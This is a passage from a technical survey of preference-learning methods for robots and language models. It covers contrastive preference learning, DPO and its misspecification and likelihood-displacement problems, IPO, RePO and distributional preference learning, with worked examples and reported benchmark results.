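The main baseline for CPL was P-IQL, which fits a reward model to the comparisons and then applies implicit Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning algorithm for fixed datasets. A second baseline was trained to imitate all the segments and then only the preferred ones. A third was trained to imitate the recorded attempts that scored best on the true reward. The researchers also ran PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm most associated with RLHF, with 3.84 million extra steps of live interaction.

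When the policies received the positions of the arm and objects as input, CPL beat the earlier methods on five of the six tasks with sparse comparisons, and did even better with dense ones. PPO did not consistently beat CPL, despite using extra data. With camera images as input and dense comparisons, CPL beat P-IQL on four tasks and tied on one, but with sparse comparisons the two were about level on most tasks. A developer with a limited labelling budget would probably see results closest to those from sparse comparisons and images, where CPL's advantage over P-IQL was mostly its simplicity.

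CPL's simplicity reduces both the number of parameters and the training time. P-IQL trains a reward function, two kinds of value function and a policy, with 9.6 million parameters in total, while CPL trains only a policy, with 2.1 million. On one graphics card, 200,000 training steps from images took 16.5 hours with P-IQL and 10.2 hours with CPL, which makes CPL 1.6 times as fast.

CPL also made better use of extra comparisons between the same segments. With 5,000 segments, more comparisons per segment improved its performance on every task except plate sliding. P-IQL sometimes got worse, apparently because its reward model no longer fitted the labels. On the door-opening task, its reward loss was near zero with two comparisons per segment and about 0.16 with sixteen. The researchers tuned all methods at 10,000 comparisons and did not retune them, so part of P-IQL's decline may be due to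 its settings.

The oracle labelled segments by regret, so these experiments show how well CPL learns when its assumption about people is true, but provide no evidence that it is true. These labels are not obviously unfair to P-IQL, which ends up treating an advantage as a reward. Hejna and colleagues prove that using an error-free advantage as the reward leads to the same optimal policy in the maximum-entropy setting, extending the earlier result by Knox and colleagues.

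A smaller test used human choices about simulated walking and hopping robots from D4RL, a collection of recorded behaviour. Another group had collected 100 choices for each dataset that included expert behaviour and 500 for each dataset taken from a learner's training history. In the scores below, 100 corresponds to an expert policy. The Preference Transformer fits a more elaborate reward model before applying implicit Q-learning.

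| Data | Human choices | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, with expert behaviour | 100 | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, training history | 500 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, with expert behaviour | 100 | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, training history | 500 | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

CPL was far ahead on one dataset, far behind on another and close to the better rival on the other two. Hejna and colleagues suggest that it did badly on the one dataset because a single person had labelled the data using rules planned in advance, which may not have matched regret. If so, we can learn little from the test about how people choose without such rules. A few hundred human choices were also too few to train the policy on, so the researchers first trained a separate model to predict which of two whole segments a person would prefer, and used it to label many more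 pairs. That model doesn't assign rewards to individual steps, but it is still a second network fitted to human choices, and any mistakes it makes pass into the policy.

Two practical limits remain. The developer has to know the annotator's discount factor, which would be hard to communicate or measure. The loss also requires the log-probability of every step in both segments at once, so long segments use a lot of memory.

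### Optimal for some reward, but whose?

Hejna and colleagues also prove that CPL's policy is the optimal policy for some reward function, no matter how little preference data it learned from. This sounds like a strong guarantee, but the proof shows how little it rules out. Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, and define the reward as

r(s, a) = α log π(a|s).

For any policy π′, the reward plus the entropy bonus averages −α KL(π′ ‖ π) in each state. This is zero if π′ behaves like π and negative otherwise, so π is optimal for this reward. The argument doesn't depend on preferences or training, so it also applies to a network with random weights, or to a delivery van that steers into a sheep 99% of the time. The van's matching reward is −0.01α for hitting the sheep and −4.6α for avoiding it.

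The result shows that CPL avoids an error that ordinary networks can make when estimating advantages. Such a network can give the best action in every state a positive score, which causes the endless loops described earlier. No reward function has optimal advantages like these, and CPL cannot produce them because its scores are normalised. Normalisation makes the scores coherent but doesn't ensure that they reflect what anybody wants. Hejna and colleagues add that further preference data "only improves" the implicit estimate of the person's reward, but this doesn't follow from the proof. If people choose by something other than regret, or make systematic mistakes, more data will bring the policy closer to the wrong target.

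Although CPL trains no reward network, its main guarantee for unlimited comparisons assumes that a single hidden reward function underlies every choice. CPL gives each segment one score, the sum of its log-probabilities, and passes the difference between two scores through the same logistic function as a Bradley-Terry model. It therefore cannot fit cyclic preferences or represent how strongly people disagree with one another.

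Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, study what happens when annotators have different goals but share a rule against unsafe behaviour. They prove that a single reward model fitted to everyone's choices will still rank safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour if everyone penalises unsafe behaviour heavily enough. But once one group supplies a large enough share of the data, the model ranks everything the way that group does. In one of their simulations, the majority wanted a robot to stand still and contributed ten times as much data as the minority, who wanted it to run. The learned reward still penalised unsafe behaviour but rated standing still too highly.

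The theorem is about reward models, but a single CPL policy fitted to the same pooled choices has no additional information to tell the groups apart. Lin and Brown address this by keeping each person's comparisons together. Their system infers a hidden variable from each person's set and learns a range of skills, with CPL as one possible training method. A second policy then combines the skills for a new task. It needs only the reward for that task because every skill already follows the shared safety rule. The improvement comes from knowing which choices came from the same person, which ordinary preference datasets often don't record.

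### Adding safety labels

Gong and colleagues take a different route to safety, asking for two kinds of feedback on each pair of segments. People say which segment does the task better, and separately label each one safe or unsafe. Their algorithm, PreSa, learns from a fixed dataset of both. It uses the CPL loss with a reference policy for the preferences, and gives every segment a score

ψ = Σ γᵗ β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)),

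where β is a scaling factor. The predicted chance that a segment is safe is σ(ψ − z), where z is the average score in the data. Training minimises the preference loss on condition that the average probability of the correct safety label is at least δ. A multiplier on the safety term rises when the policy violates this condition and falls when it does not, so the developer sets a level of strictness and not a fixed exchange rate between safety and performance.

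Skalse and Abate showed that a single reward cannot, in general, express a hard constraint of this sort. PreSa only partly enforces one. Its preference loss and its safety constraint both act on the same sum of log-probability ratios. When an unsafe segment beats a safe one on task performance, the preference loss favors a higher score for the unsafe segment, while the constraint requires a lower one, so the policy cannot satisfy both for that pair. The constraint also concerns how well the policy classifies recorded segments, so meeting it does not guarantee that the policy will act safely in situations its own actions lead to.

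In simulation, Gong and colleagues used 10,000 pairs per task and measured cost on a scale where anything up to 1 counts as safe. PreSa stayed within the limit on 14 of the 17 tasks in their main table. Its average costs on the three groups of tasks were 0.8, 0.3 and 0.4, compared with 1.5, 1.7 and 1.3 for the main baseline, a version of Safe RLHF that learns separate reward and cost models. But PreSa also earned a lower average reward in every group (0.28 against 0.53 in the worst case).

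The simulated preferences were based on total reward, although CPL's loss assumes that people judge segments by regret. Gong and colleagues justify this by pointing out that rewards and optimal advantages lead to the same optimal policy. But the two can still rank a pair of segments differently, as they did for the two clips of a car.

They also tested PreSa with human feedback on two simulated driving tasks, crossing an intersection and making a U-turn. For comparison, they trained ordinary CPL on people's overall preferences, which mixed performance and safety. Human judges rated 85% of PreSa's drives as safe, 77% of CPL's and 63% of Safe RLHF's, and also preferred PreSa's task performance. The evaluation used ten drives per method across three training runs, so the gap between PreSa and CPL comes from a handful of drives. PreSa also received more information per pair, with two safety labels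 as well as a preference. The result supports asking about safety separately, but it doesn't show that PreSa combines the answers better than another method would.

### Labels from demonstrations

Most other methods derived from CPL are in robotics. The loss in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* keeps CPL's log-probability and subtracts a second term, which measures how far the policy that produced each segment is expected to diverge from the optimal one afterwards. Computing this term requires a record of which policy produced each segment. Developers who generate their own data have this record, but those who use other people's recordings may not. When Kim and colleagues adapted this approach to language models, they replaced the entropy bonus with the usual penalty for diverging from a reference policy.

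Several groups have applied CPL's loss to diffusion policies, which generate a robot's movements by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. In *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies*, Luu, Ton and colleagues (2026) build on three such methods, GRAPE, FKPD and UAPA, without using human labels. They start from a policy that succeeds about 40% of the time and record 500 of its attempts. An algorithm compares the camera images from each attempt with those from expert demonstrations and estimates how much of the task the robot has completed in the right order at each moment. Of two segments, the one with the larger gain in progress is labeled preferred. The researchers then train the policy on these labels with the version of CPL that uses a reference policy.

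Using the gain rather than the level makes a large difference. When Luu and colleagues labelled segments by adding up the level of progress at each step, a diffusion policy ended up lifting an object only 32% of the time, less often than when it started. With labels based on the gain, it succeeded 97% of the time. Adding up levels favours any segment from late in the task, even if the robot is doing nothing useful. The gain is also close to what the regret model would use. In a deterministic task where all the reward comes at the end, the negated regret of an earlier segment is the value of its final state minus the value of its starting state, and progress stands in for value.

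Luu and colleagues also ran CPL with labels based on the benchmark's true rewards. On the three tasks where rewards arrive throughout, these labels and the progress labels worked about equally well, with one exception. On the two tasks with sparse rewards, the progress labels did better, because the true rewards barely distinguish one segment from another. The team also discarded pairs whose gains were too similar. The strictest filter gave nearly perfect labels but poor policies, because too few pairs remained. The researchers expect the method to struggle on tasks where a robot must undo some of its work before finishing.

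The preference labels in this system come from a formula that gives each segment a numerical score, rather than from people. The MetaWorld oracle's labels and PreSa's simulated preferences also came from numerical scores. Because the training data in all these cases was based on a scalar score, the policies could not have learned anything about preferences that such a score can't express.

### Asking again during training

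CPL learns from a dataset collected in advance. SP3O, a separate algorithm from Assmus and colleagues, also works without a reward model but collects new comparisons throughout training. It uses comparisons to estimate which way to adjust the policy, in the manner of PPO, rather than treating log-probabilities as advantages as CPL does.

In each round, the algorithm runs the current policy and cuts its behaviour into segments. It collects several judgments on each pair of segments and converts the share of votes into an estimated difference in return by inverting the logistic function, so a 73% share becomes a difference of about 1. It then raises the probability of the actions in the better segment in proportion to that difference, while limiting how far the policy can change before new behaviour is collected.

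Because SP3O relies on people's rough guesses about what happens after a segment ends, Assmus and colleagues face a trade-off in segment length. Longer segments reduce the effect of errors in those guesses, but a fixed amount of footage then yields fewer comparisons, and the bound on sampling error grows with the square root of the length. With a discount factor of 0.99, going from 5 steps to 50 cuts the weight on errors in the guesses from 0.96 to 0.61, while the sampling error bound roughly triples. In simulations with a running robot, the best length increased with the amount of footage, as the theory predicts.

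On three simulated robots, SP3O beat three other methods without reward models at the longest time horizon, at least with the best of the three segment lengths tried. When used to make a language model's output less toxic, it did better than an online form of direct preference optimisation and about as well as P3O, the method it generalises. Allowing longer outputs made SP3O learn faster and the other two learn more slowly. Neither experiment included CPL, so it is unclear whether SP3O or CPL would do better on the same task.

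This method needs much more feedback. For the robot experiments, Assmus and colleagues simulated 50 answers to every comparison. With attempts of 1,000 steps and segments of 50, that comes to 900 pairs and 45,000 answers for each of 100 policy updates, or 4.5 million answers in all. They acknowledge that the method suits only settings where feedback is easy to obtain, and suggest getting it from an AI or a learned preference model.

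## Direct preference optimisation and the reward it still contains

Researchers have mostly used contrastive preference learning (CPL) to train robots. For language models, the best-known way to skip the reward model is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). DPO turns the standard RLHF objective into a loss on the policy.

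### Solving for the reward

RLHF's second stage maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. For a given reward function r, define

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses y. This policy starts from the reference policy and boosts each response according to its reward, and dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logs and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

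r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Substituting this expression into the RLHF objective gives β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_r) for one prompt. Only the KL term depends on π, and it is smallest when π equals π_r, so π_r is the optimal policy.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A with a reward of 2 and B with a reward of 1. Suppose also that the reference policy produces each half the time and β is 1. Then Z is 5.05, and the optimal policy produces A 73% of the time. The log ratios are 0.38 for A and −0.62 for B, and adding log Z, which is 1.62, recovers the rewards of 2 and 1.

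Nobody can compute Z for a real language model. A model that chooses among 100,000 tokens can write 10⁵⁰⁰ different responses of 100 tokens each. But the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels. Replacing π_r with a trainable policy π gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x))).

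Training starts with π equal to π_ref, so every log ratio is 0 and every comparison has a loss of 0.693. Each comparison pushes the two log-probabilities further apart, weighted by the probability the model currently gives to the opposite choice. Comparisons the model already predicts well therefore have little effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler method without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

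In the DPO paper's tests, on models of up to six billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF with PPO. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries of forum posts above human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. Human judges who compared the two methods' summaries directly chose DPO's 58% of the time.

### The implicit reward

The quantity β log(π/π_ref) is DPO's implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward function can be matched by the implicit reward of some policy, in the sense that both give the same differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. DPO is therefore as expressive as an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model. It also gives each response a single score, so it has the same trouble with cyclic preferences and with annotators who disagree.

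Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is a special case of CPL in which each segment is a single step (the whole response) and both segments start from the same state (the prompt). The advantage of a response is then its reward minus the value of the prompt. When a penalty for departing from the reference policy replaces the entropy bonus, that value is β log Z(x), the term that cancelled above. Regret and reward therefore predict the same choices, so DPO does not have to assume which one people judge by.

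The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the DPO loss is the same as the CPL loss with a reference policy, no discounting and one token per step. In CPL's terms, each token's log ratio is an advantage.

### When the policy cannot express the answer

The derivation assumes that training can reach π_r for any reward r. This would be true if the policy could adjust the probability of each response to each prompt separately. But a language model has far fewer parameters than possible responses, so changing the probability of one response also changes others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO and RLHF can then produce different results.

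When π_r is not reachable, RLHF searches for the reachable policy with the best trade-off between reward and the KL penalty. DPO searches for the reachable policy whose implicit reward best predicts the comparisons, with more weight on pairs that people compared more often. Predicting the common comparisons well does not guarantee that the policy earns a high reward.

Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. Raising θ makes A more likely and B less likely, so A and B cannot both be more likely than C.

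The implicit rewards of A, B and C are βθ, −βθ and 0, up to a shared constant. People prefer A to C by a reward gap of 1, so comparisons between A and C pull βθ towards 1. B is better than both A and C, so the other comparisons pull βθ below zero. If nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, DPO sets θ close to 1/β. The table shows this limiting case with β = 10.

| | True reward | Start | After DPO | After RLHF |
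|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 33.3% | 36.7% | 31.6% |
| B | 3 | 33.3% | 30.1% | 35.1% |
| C | 1 | 33.3% | 33.2% | 33.3% |
| Expected reward | | 2.00 | 1.97 | 2.02 |

DPO has made the best response the least likely and lowered the expected reward, even though people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and the data are unlimited. The changes are small because β is large. With β = 1, the expected reward would fall to 1.85. If the other two pairs are equally common, DPO moves in the wrong direction once A is compared with C more than about 3.6 times as often as each of them.

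The table assumes that RLHF has learned the true rewards. An unrestricted reward model would learn them from the same unlimited data, provided that people compared B with the others at least occasionally. But real reward models are neural networks with their own limits, and Gopalan and colleagues leave the resulting errors out of their analysis. The example therefore shows that DPO can fail where an accurate reward model would succeed, but not how often real reward models are accurate enough to do so.

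In the three-response example, DPO fails even though coverage is as good as it can be, with every response starting at a probability of one third. The failure is therefore different from a lack of data about some responses. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes a result by Yuda Song and colleagues on that other problem. To guarantee the best policy, DPO needs data that cover the responses of every policy it might consider, while online reinforcement learning needs only data that cover the responses of the best one.

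### AuxDPO: adding offsets to the implicit reward

Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix called AuxDPO. It relies on many different reward functions leading RLHF to the same policy when the policy's options are limited. In the example, a small change in θ shifts probability between A and B and leaves C's almost unchanged. For large β, RLHF's choice of θ therefore depends only on the difference between the rewards of A and B, so adding the same amount to both would not affect it.

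AuxDPO lets the implicit reward include such additions. If βθ is −0.5, the policy's own implicit rewards are −0.5, 0.5 and 0. Adding an offset of 1.5 for both A and B changes these to 1, 2 and 0, which have the same gaps as the true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model then predicts every comparison correctly, so the result no longer depends on which pairs are most common. When β is 10, the policy ends up with θ = −0.05, about the same value as under RLHF.

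On a real dataset, AuxDPO learns an offset for each response in each comparison and adds it to that response's implicit reward in the DPO loss. A penalty discourages offsets that would have changed RLHF's policy. To compute it, the algorithm multiplies each offset by the gradient of the reference policy's log-probability for that response with respect to the model's parameters, averages the results, and penalises any deviation from zero.

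This condition is harder to use than the example suggests. It contains one equation for each trainable parameter, and a large language model usually has many more parameters than the dataset has responses. In general, only all-zero offsets satisfy so many equations, and they would turn AuxDPO back into DPO. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues therefore apply the penalty to one batch of data at a time and keep the offsets' overall size above zero. This condition is looser than the one in their theorem, so the theorem doesn't directly explain the method's results on large models.

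AuxDPO outperformed DPO when the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The original model answered 25.4% correctly. DPO raised this to 27.1% and AuxDPO to 39.3%. When the researchers trained on preferences made from MMLU-Pro's own questions instead, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%.

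They also tested how often three models gave the better response a higher probability than the worse one. AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve comparisons, though IPO, a variant described below, beat AuxDPO in one. AuxDPO's advantage over DPO was also clear when only a small part of the network could change. This fits the theory, since restricting the policy more should make the problem worse. But the experiments did not include RLHF, so they do not show whether AuxDPO reaches the policy that RLHF would have found.

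### When the preferred response becomes less likely

Like the CPL loss, the DPO loss depends only on the gap between two scores, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. Suppose training lowers the probability of the preferred response from 40% to 20% and that of the rejected response from 30% to 5%. With β = 1, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.288. The combined probability of all other responses rises from 30% to 75%, but the loss does not measure their quality.

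Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). Displacement is harmful when the probability goes to worse responses, but it isn't always a mistake. In the three-response example, an unrestricted RLHF policy with β = 1 would lower the probability of A from 33% to 24% because B is better than A, even though A beats C.

To see where the lost probability goes, the researchers trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1% at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Training Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" raised the probability of "No" and "Never". The same happened with IPO, and with models that had not first learned to imitate the preferred answers.

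Their explanation is geometric. A language model turns the text so far into a vector and scores each possible next word by how well that word's own vector lines up with it. A training step moves the text's vector in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's. Suppose the words' vectors differ only along one direction, from disagreement to agreement, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at 2. If "No" is preferred to "Never", the step moves the text's vector towards agreement. This raises the score of "No" relative to "Never", but it raises the score of "Yes" most.

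For longer responses, the researchers derived a similarity measure called the CHES score. They sum the model's internal vectors separately over the preferred response and over the rejected one. The score is the inner product of the two sums minus the squared length of the preferred response's sum. Pairs with high scores caused the most displacement in the datasets they examined.

The danger is clearest in safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented this drop and worked better than adding a loss term for imitating the preferred responses. Developers who build comparisons from two similar refusals should probably be especially careful.

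Displacement also affects prompts outside the training set. *DPO-Shift* (2025) compared models before and after DPO on test data and found that the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected responses had dropped sharply.

### Do implicit rewards generalise worse?

An explicit reward model and an implicit one can start from the same network and train on the same comparisons with the same loss. The explicit model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the finished response, while the implicit reward sums the log ratios of the response's specific tokens. Two responses that mean the same thing can therefore receive quite different implicit rewards.

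The first evidence about unfamiliar data, published in 2023, favoured DPO. Rafailov and colleagues trained policies on forum posts, then tested them on summarising news articles. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries 36% of the time, and PPO's 26% of the time. The researchers called for more comprehensive study. Their test compared trained policies, so it did not show which reward model ranked new responses more accurately.

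Noam Razin and colleagues compared implicit and explicit reward models in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) and found that implicit ones rely more heavily on superficial cues in the choice of tokens. As a result, they often ranked responses less accurately than explicit ones, both when the test data was worded differently from the training data and when the two were similar. The researchers argue against a popular explanation, that an implicit reward model's task is harder because it must be able to write good responses as well as recognise them.

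This is a reason for developers who want to score new responses to keep a separate reward model. It matters less if they want only the trained policy, although a policy that has learned the wrong cues may also write worse responses to unfamiliar prompts.

### Dropping the Bradley-Terry link

Many variants of DPO change the reference policy but keep the Bradley-Terry formula, which passes the difference between two scores through the logistic function. In *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One*, Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar (2025) repeat the DPO derivation with a general prior in place of π_ref, and recover several of these variants by choosing different priors. One is SimPO, which divides a response's log-probability by its length and needs no reference model. The priors for some of the variants contain the policy being trained, but the derivation treats the prior as fixed, so the match is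 partly formal.

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), by Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, drops that link. Let z be the difference between the two implicit rewards, as in DPO. Raheja and Pochhi give the IPO loss as

loss = (z − 1)².

If everyone prefers A to B, DPO's loss keeps falling as z grows, so the best fit drives B's probability relative to A's to zero, whatever the value of β. IPO's loss is instead lowest at z = 1. If a share p of people prefer A, the best value of z is log(p/(1 − p)) for DPO and 2p − 1 for IPO. At 73% agreement, these values are 1 and 0.46, and at 99% they are 4.6 and 0.98. As agreement nears 100%, each further percentage point therefore changes the best z far less for IPO than for DPO.

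IPO maximises the chance that the policy's response beats one from the reference policy, minus the usual KL penalty. Xu, Ye and colleagues call this chance the total preference in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025). It is defined even when people's preferences are cyclic. But IPO still scores each response with a single number, its average win rate against the reference policy. In Xing's example, where most people prefer A to B but B has the higher average win rate, IPO would also favour B if the reference policy produced all three responses equally often.

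The same dependence on the reference policy creates a practical problem, because the formula assumes that this policy generated the recorded responses, but many preference datasets contain responses from other models. Xu and colleagues propose an estimator that combines a model of the reference policy with a model of people's preferences, and prove that it gives the right answer with unlimited data if either model is correct.

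### Adding regret to the loss

Kim and colleagues, who applied regret to language models, change the score for a different reason. They assume that people judge a step by what is likely to follow it. Their method, RePO, estimates the score of a step as

α [log(π(step)/π_ref(step)) + average over later steps of log(π(later step)/μ(later step))].

Here μ is the policy that wrote the response. The first term is the same as in DPO, with α in the role of β. The second is lower when the policy being trained would be unlikely to continue as the recorded response did. Suppose α is 1 and the policy makes the current step 1.2 times as likely as the reference policy does, so DPO's term is 0.18. μ gave the two remaining steps probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, and the policy gives them 0.5 and 0.4. The average of their log ratios is −0.44, so the total is −0.26. The current step would count in the response's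 favour under DPO, but here the later steps make it count against the response.

RePO requires μ, the probability of each token under the model that wrote the response. When μ is unavailable, a simpler version called RePO_det omits it and averages log π over the later steps. Both versions still pass the difference between two scores through the logistic function, so they also have the limits of a single score.

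RePO made large gains over DPO on AlpacaEval 2, but its results in mathematics were more mixed. For the mathematics tests, Kim and colleagues trained on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. A four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 61.2% of the MATH benchmark before this training, 56.7% after DPO and 65.5% after RePO. On the Minerva problems, however, DPO scored higher than RePO, with 27.2% against 22.4%. KTO, which learns from separate labels of good and bad responses, scored highest of the three on MATH with 67.4%, so using regret is not the only way to improve on DPO.

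Another experiment tested whether RePO already favours complete solutions. Kim and colleagues cut the last 16 to 80 tokens, including the answer, from correct solutions and added comparisons in which the full version beat the shortened one. With 30,000 of these comparisons, DPO's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 72.6% to 77.7% for the smaller of two models, while RePO's fell from 80.5% to 80.3%. They conclude that DPO has to learn from extra data what RePO's loss already contains. However, in their main results, a DPO model of the same size scored 77.3% without the extra comparisons, so differences between training runs may account for much of DPO's gain.

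### Where developers use direct methods

DPO needs no separate reward model and no new responses during training, which made it popular with companies and open-source developers, as Gopalan and colleagues note. In recent model reports, it often appears alongside reinforcement learning. Meta said in April 2025 that it had trained Llama 4 with supervised fine-tuning, then online reinforcement learning, then a light round of DPO to fix remaining problems with response quality. The Allen Institute for AI used DPO between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for Olmo 3, released in November 2025.

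Explicit reward models remain useful for scoring responses the policy writes during training when no program can check the answer. Alibaba's report on Qwen3 (2025) describes a reward model, trained on human preferences, for tasks without a reference answer. The Rufus-Air recipe from 2026 also includes an explicit reward model.

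## Distributional preference learning: a range of values for each response

Contrastive methods don't use a separate reward model but still give each response a single score. Distributional preference learning (DPL) keeps the reward model but has it predict a range of values for each response. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) developed DPL in *Distributional Preference Learning* after working out what an ordinary reward model learns when people disagree for reasons missing from its input.

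### Hidden context and where it comes from

These missing reasons are the hidden context. Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Preference Learning in Alignment*, gives the example of annotators comparing summaries. Developers tend to assume that the annotators' choices depend only on how good the summaries are, but those choices may also depend on facts about the annotators that the reward model isn't given.

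Siththaranjan and colleagues write the value of a response as u(a, z), where a is the response and z is the hidden context. In each comparison, the person picks the response with the higher value in their context. The dataset omits z, so a reward model can learn only from the pooled result:

P(a preferred to b) = share of contexts in which u(a, z) > u(b, z), counting ties as half.

This definition covers four problems that researchers had mostly studied separately. First, people have different preferences, in which case z is the person answering. Second, annotators may judge by different objectives, as when a developer asks some which response is more helpful and others which is less harmful, then pools their answers. Third, people may know something that isn't in the reward model's input, such as the day of the week or the time of year. Fourth, people make mistakes. If a person's judgement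 of each response is its true value plus independent, normally distributed noise, the definition reproduces the Thurstone-Mosteller model, which is older than the Bradley-Terry model and uses the normal curve in place of the logistic one.

A developer would want to treat these sources differently. Averaging is sensible for careless mistakes, but it can be a bad way to handle two groups who want different things. Pooled win rates, however, don't show which source they reflect.

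### Why the fitted scores follow the Borda count

The paper's main theorem generalises Xing's example. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to such data ranks responses by Borda count, which is their average win rate. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a reward model that can give each response any score.

To see why, consider what happens to the log loss when the score r(a) of one response rises slightly. The loss changes in proportion to the sum, over every other response c, of

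σ(r(a) − r(c)) − P(a preferred to c).

At the best fit this sum is zero, since otherwise a small change in r(a) would lower the loss. Dividing by the number of other responses gives

average over c of σ(r(a) − r(c)) = average over c of P(a preferred to c).

The right side is the Borda count of a, and the left side is the average win rate that the fitted model predicts for it. The fitted model therefore matches every response's average win rate, even when it gets individual pairs wrong. In Xing's example with three options, the fitted scores predict that B wins 53% of the time against A and 75% against C. The true figures are 40% and 88%, but both pairs average 64%.

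If we add to each side a response's 50% chance of beating an identical copy of itself, the left side becomes the same increasing function of the score for every response. A response with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher score.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the identity behind this argument is as old as the Bradley-Terry model and already appears in Zermelo's work. Siththaranjan and colleagues used it to show that the fit combines hidden contexts according to a voting rule.

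Adding a candidate can change the ranking of the others under this voting rule. Suppose a developer adds a paraphrase of B to Xing's three options, and the paraphrase ties with B and does equally well against A and C. The tie lowers B's average from 64% to 59.3%, while A's stays at 60%. A now ranks first, although nobody's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues expect this problem to be common with language models, which often produce many versions of the same answer. They describe a remedy by Ariel Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to responses with many near-copies, but the developer then has to decide how to measure similarity.

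The rule can also change with how the data is prepared. Some developers collect several votes on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, the fit then ranks responses by how many of these majority contests they win, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. In Xing's example, A would come first because it beats both rivals. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a developer who knows the win rate for every pair can compute the Copeland ranking directly. Win rates aren't enough for plurality voting, which counts first places and so requires each person's full ranking. Among rules that award points for each position in a ranking, only the Borda count can be computed from pairwise win rates.

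Real reward models don't satisfy the theorem's assumption that each response's score can be set independently, because the same network parameters produce all the scores. Halpern and colleagues describe a result by Ge and colleagues showing that a reward model computing a weighted sum of fixed features can score one response below another even if every annotator prefers the first. The Borda count never does this, so a real reward model may fall short of the ideal the theorem describes.

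### The college-aid example

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose AI assistant helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers are well off and would rather read about something else.

Suppose that the information is worth −1 to the richer 80% of students and +10 to the other 20%, and that leaving it out is worth 0 to everyone. The average value of including it is

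0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2,

so by this standard the assistant should include it. But 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out. The fitted reward for leaving it out is therefore higher by ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39.

RLHF can amplify this gap until the policy almost never mentions the grant. If the reference policy mentions it half the time, the optimal policy mentions it 20% of the time when β is 1 and about one time in a million (odds of 4¹⁰ to 1 against) when β is 0.1.

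The calculation does not use the +10. The comparisons would be the same if the information were worth +3 to poorer students, but the average would then be −0.2 and leaving the information out would be the better choice. No method that receives only comparisons can always recover the average value. A developer could in principle ask people for numerical ratings instead, since fitting those by least squares recovers the average if different people use the scale in the same way.

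The Borda count can also be written as an average of percentiles. It replaces the value of a response in each context z with its percentile among all responses in that context, then averages over contexts. Taking percentiles compresses extreme values. If the values are normally distributed, improving a response from average to one standard deviation above average gains it 34 percentile points, while improving it from two to three standard deviations above gains only 2. The Borda count therefore reflects that poorer students rank the grant information first, but not how much they need it.

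That isn't always a fault. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous, and a rule that averages raw values would serve them whenever their preferences were strong enough.

A simulation in the paper shows how large the effect can be. Each option is a number a between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 are always worth a, while those from 0.8 upwards are worth 2a in half of all contexts and nothing in the rest. Every option has an average value of a, so the option at 1 is the best on average, but its Borda count is only 0.55, the same as for the option at 0.45. When the researchers fitted an ordinary reward model, its scores closely followed the Borda count and dropped sharply at 0.8.

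### When the fitted ranking matches the average

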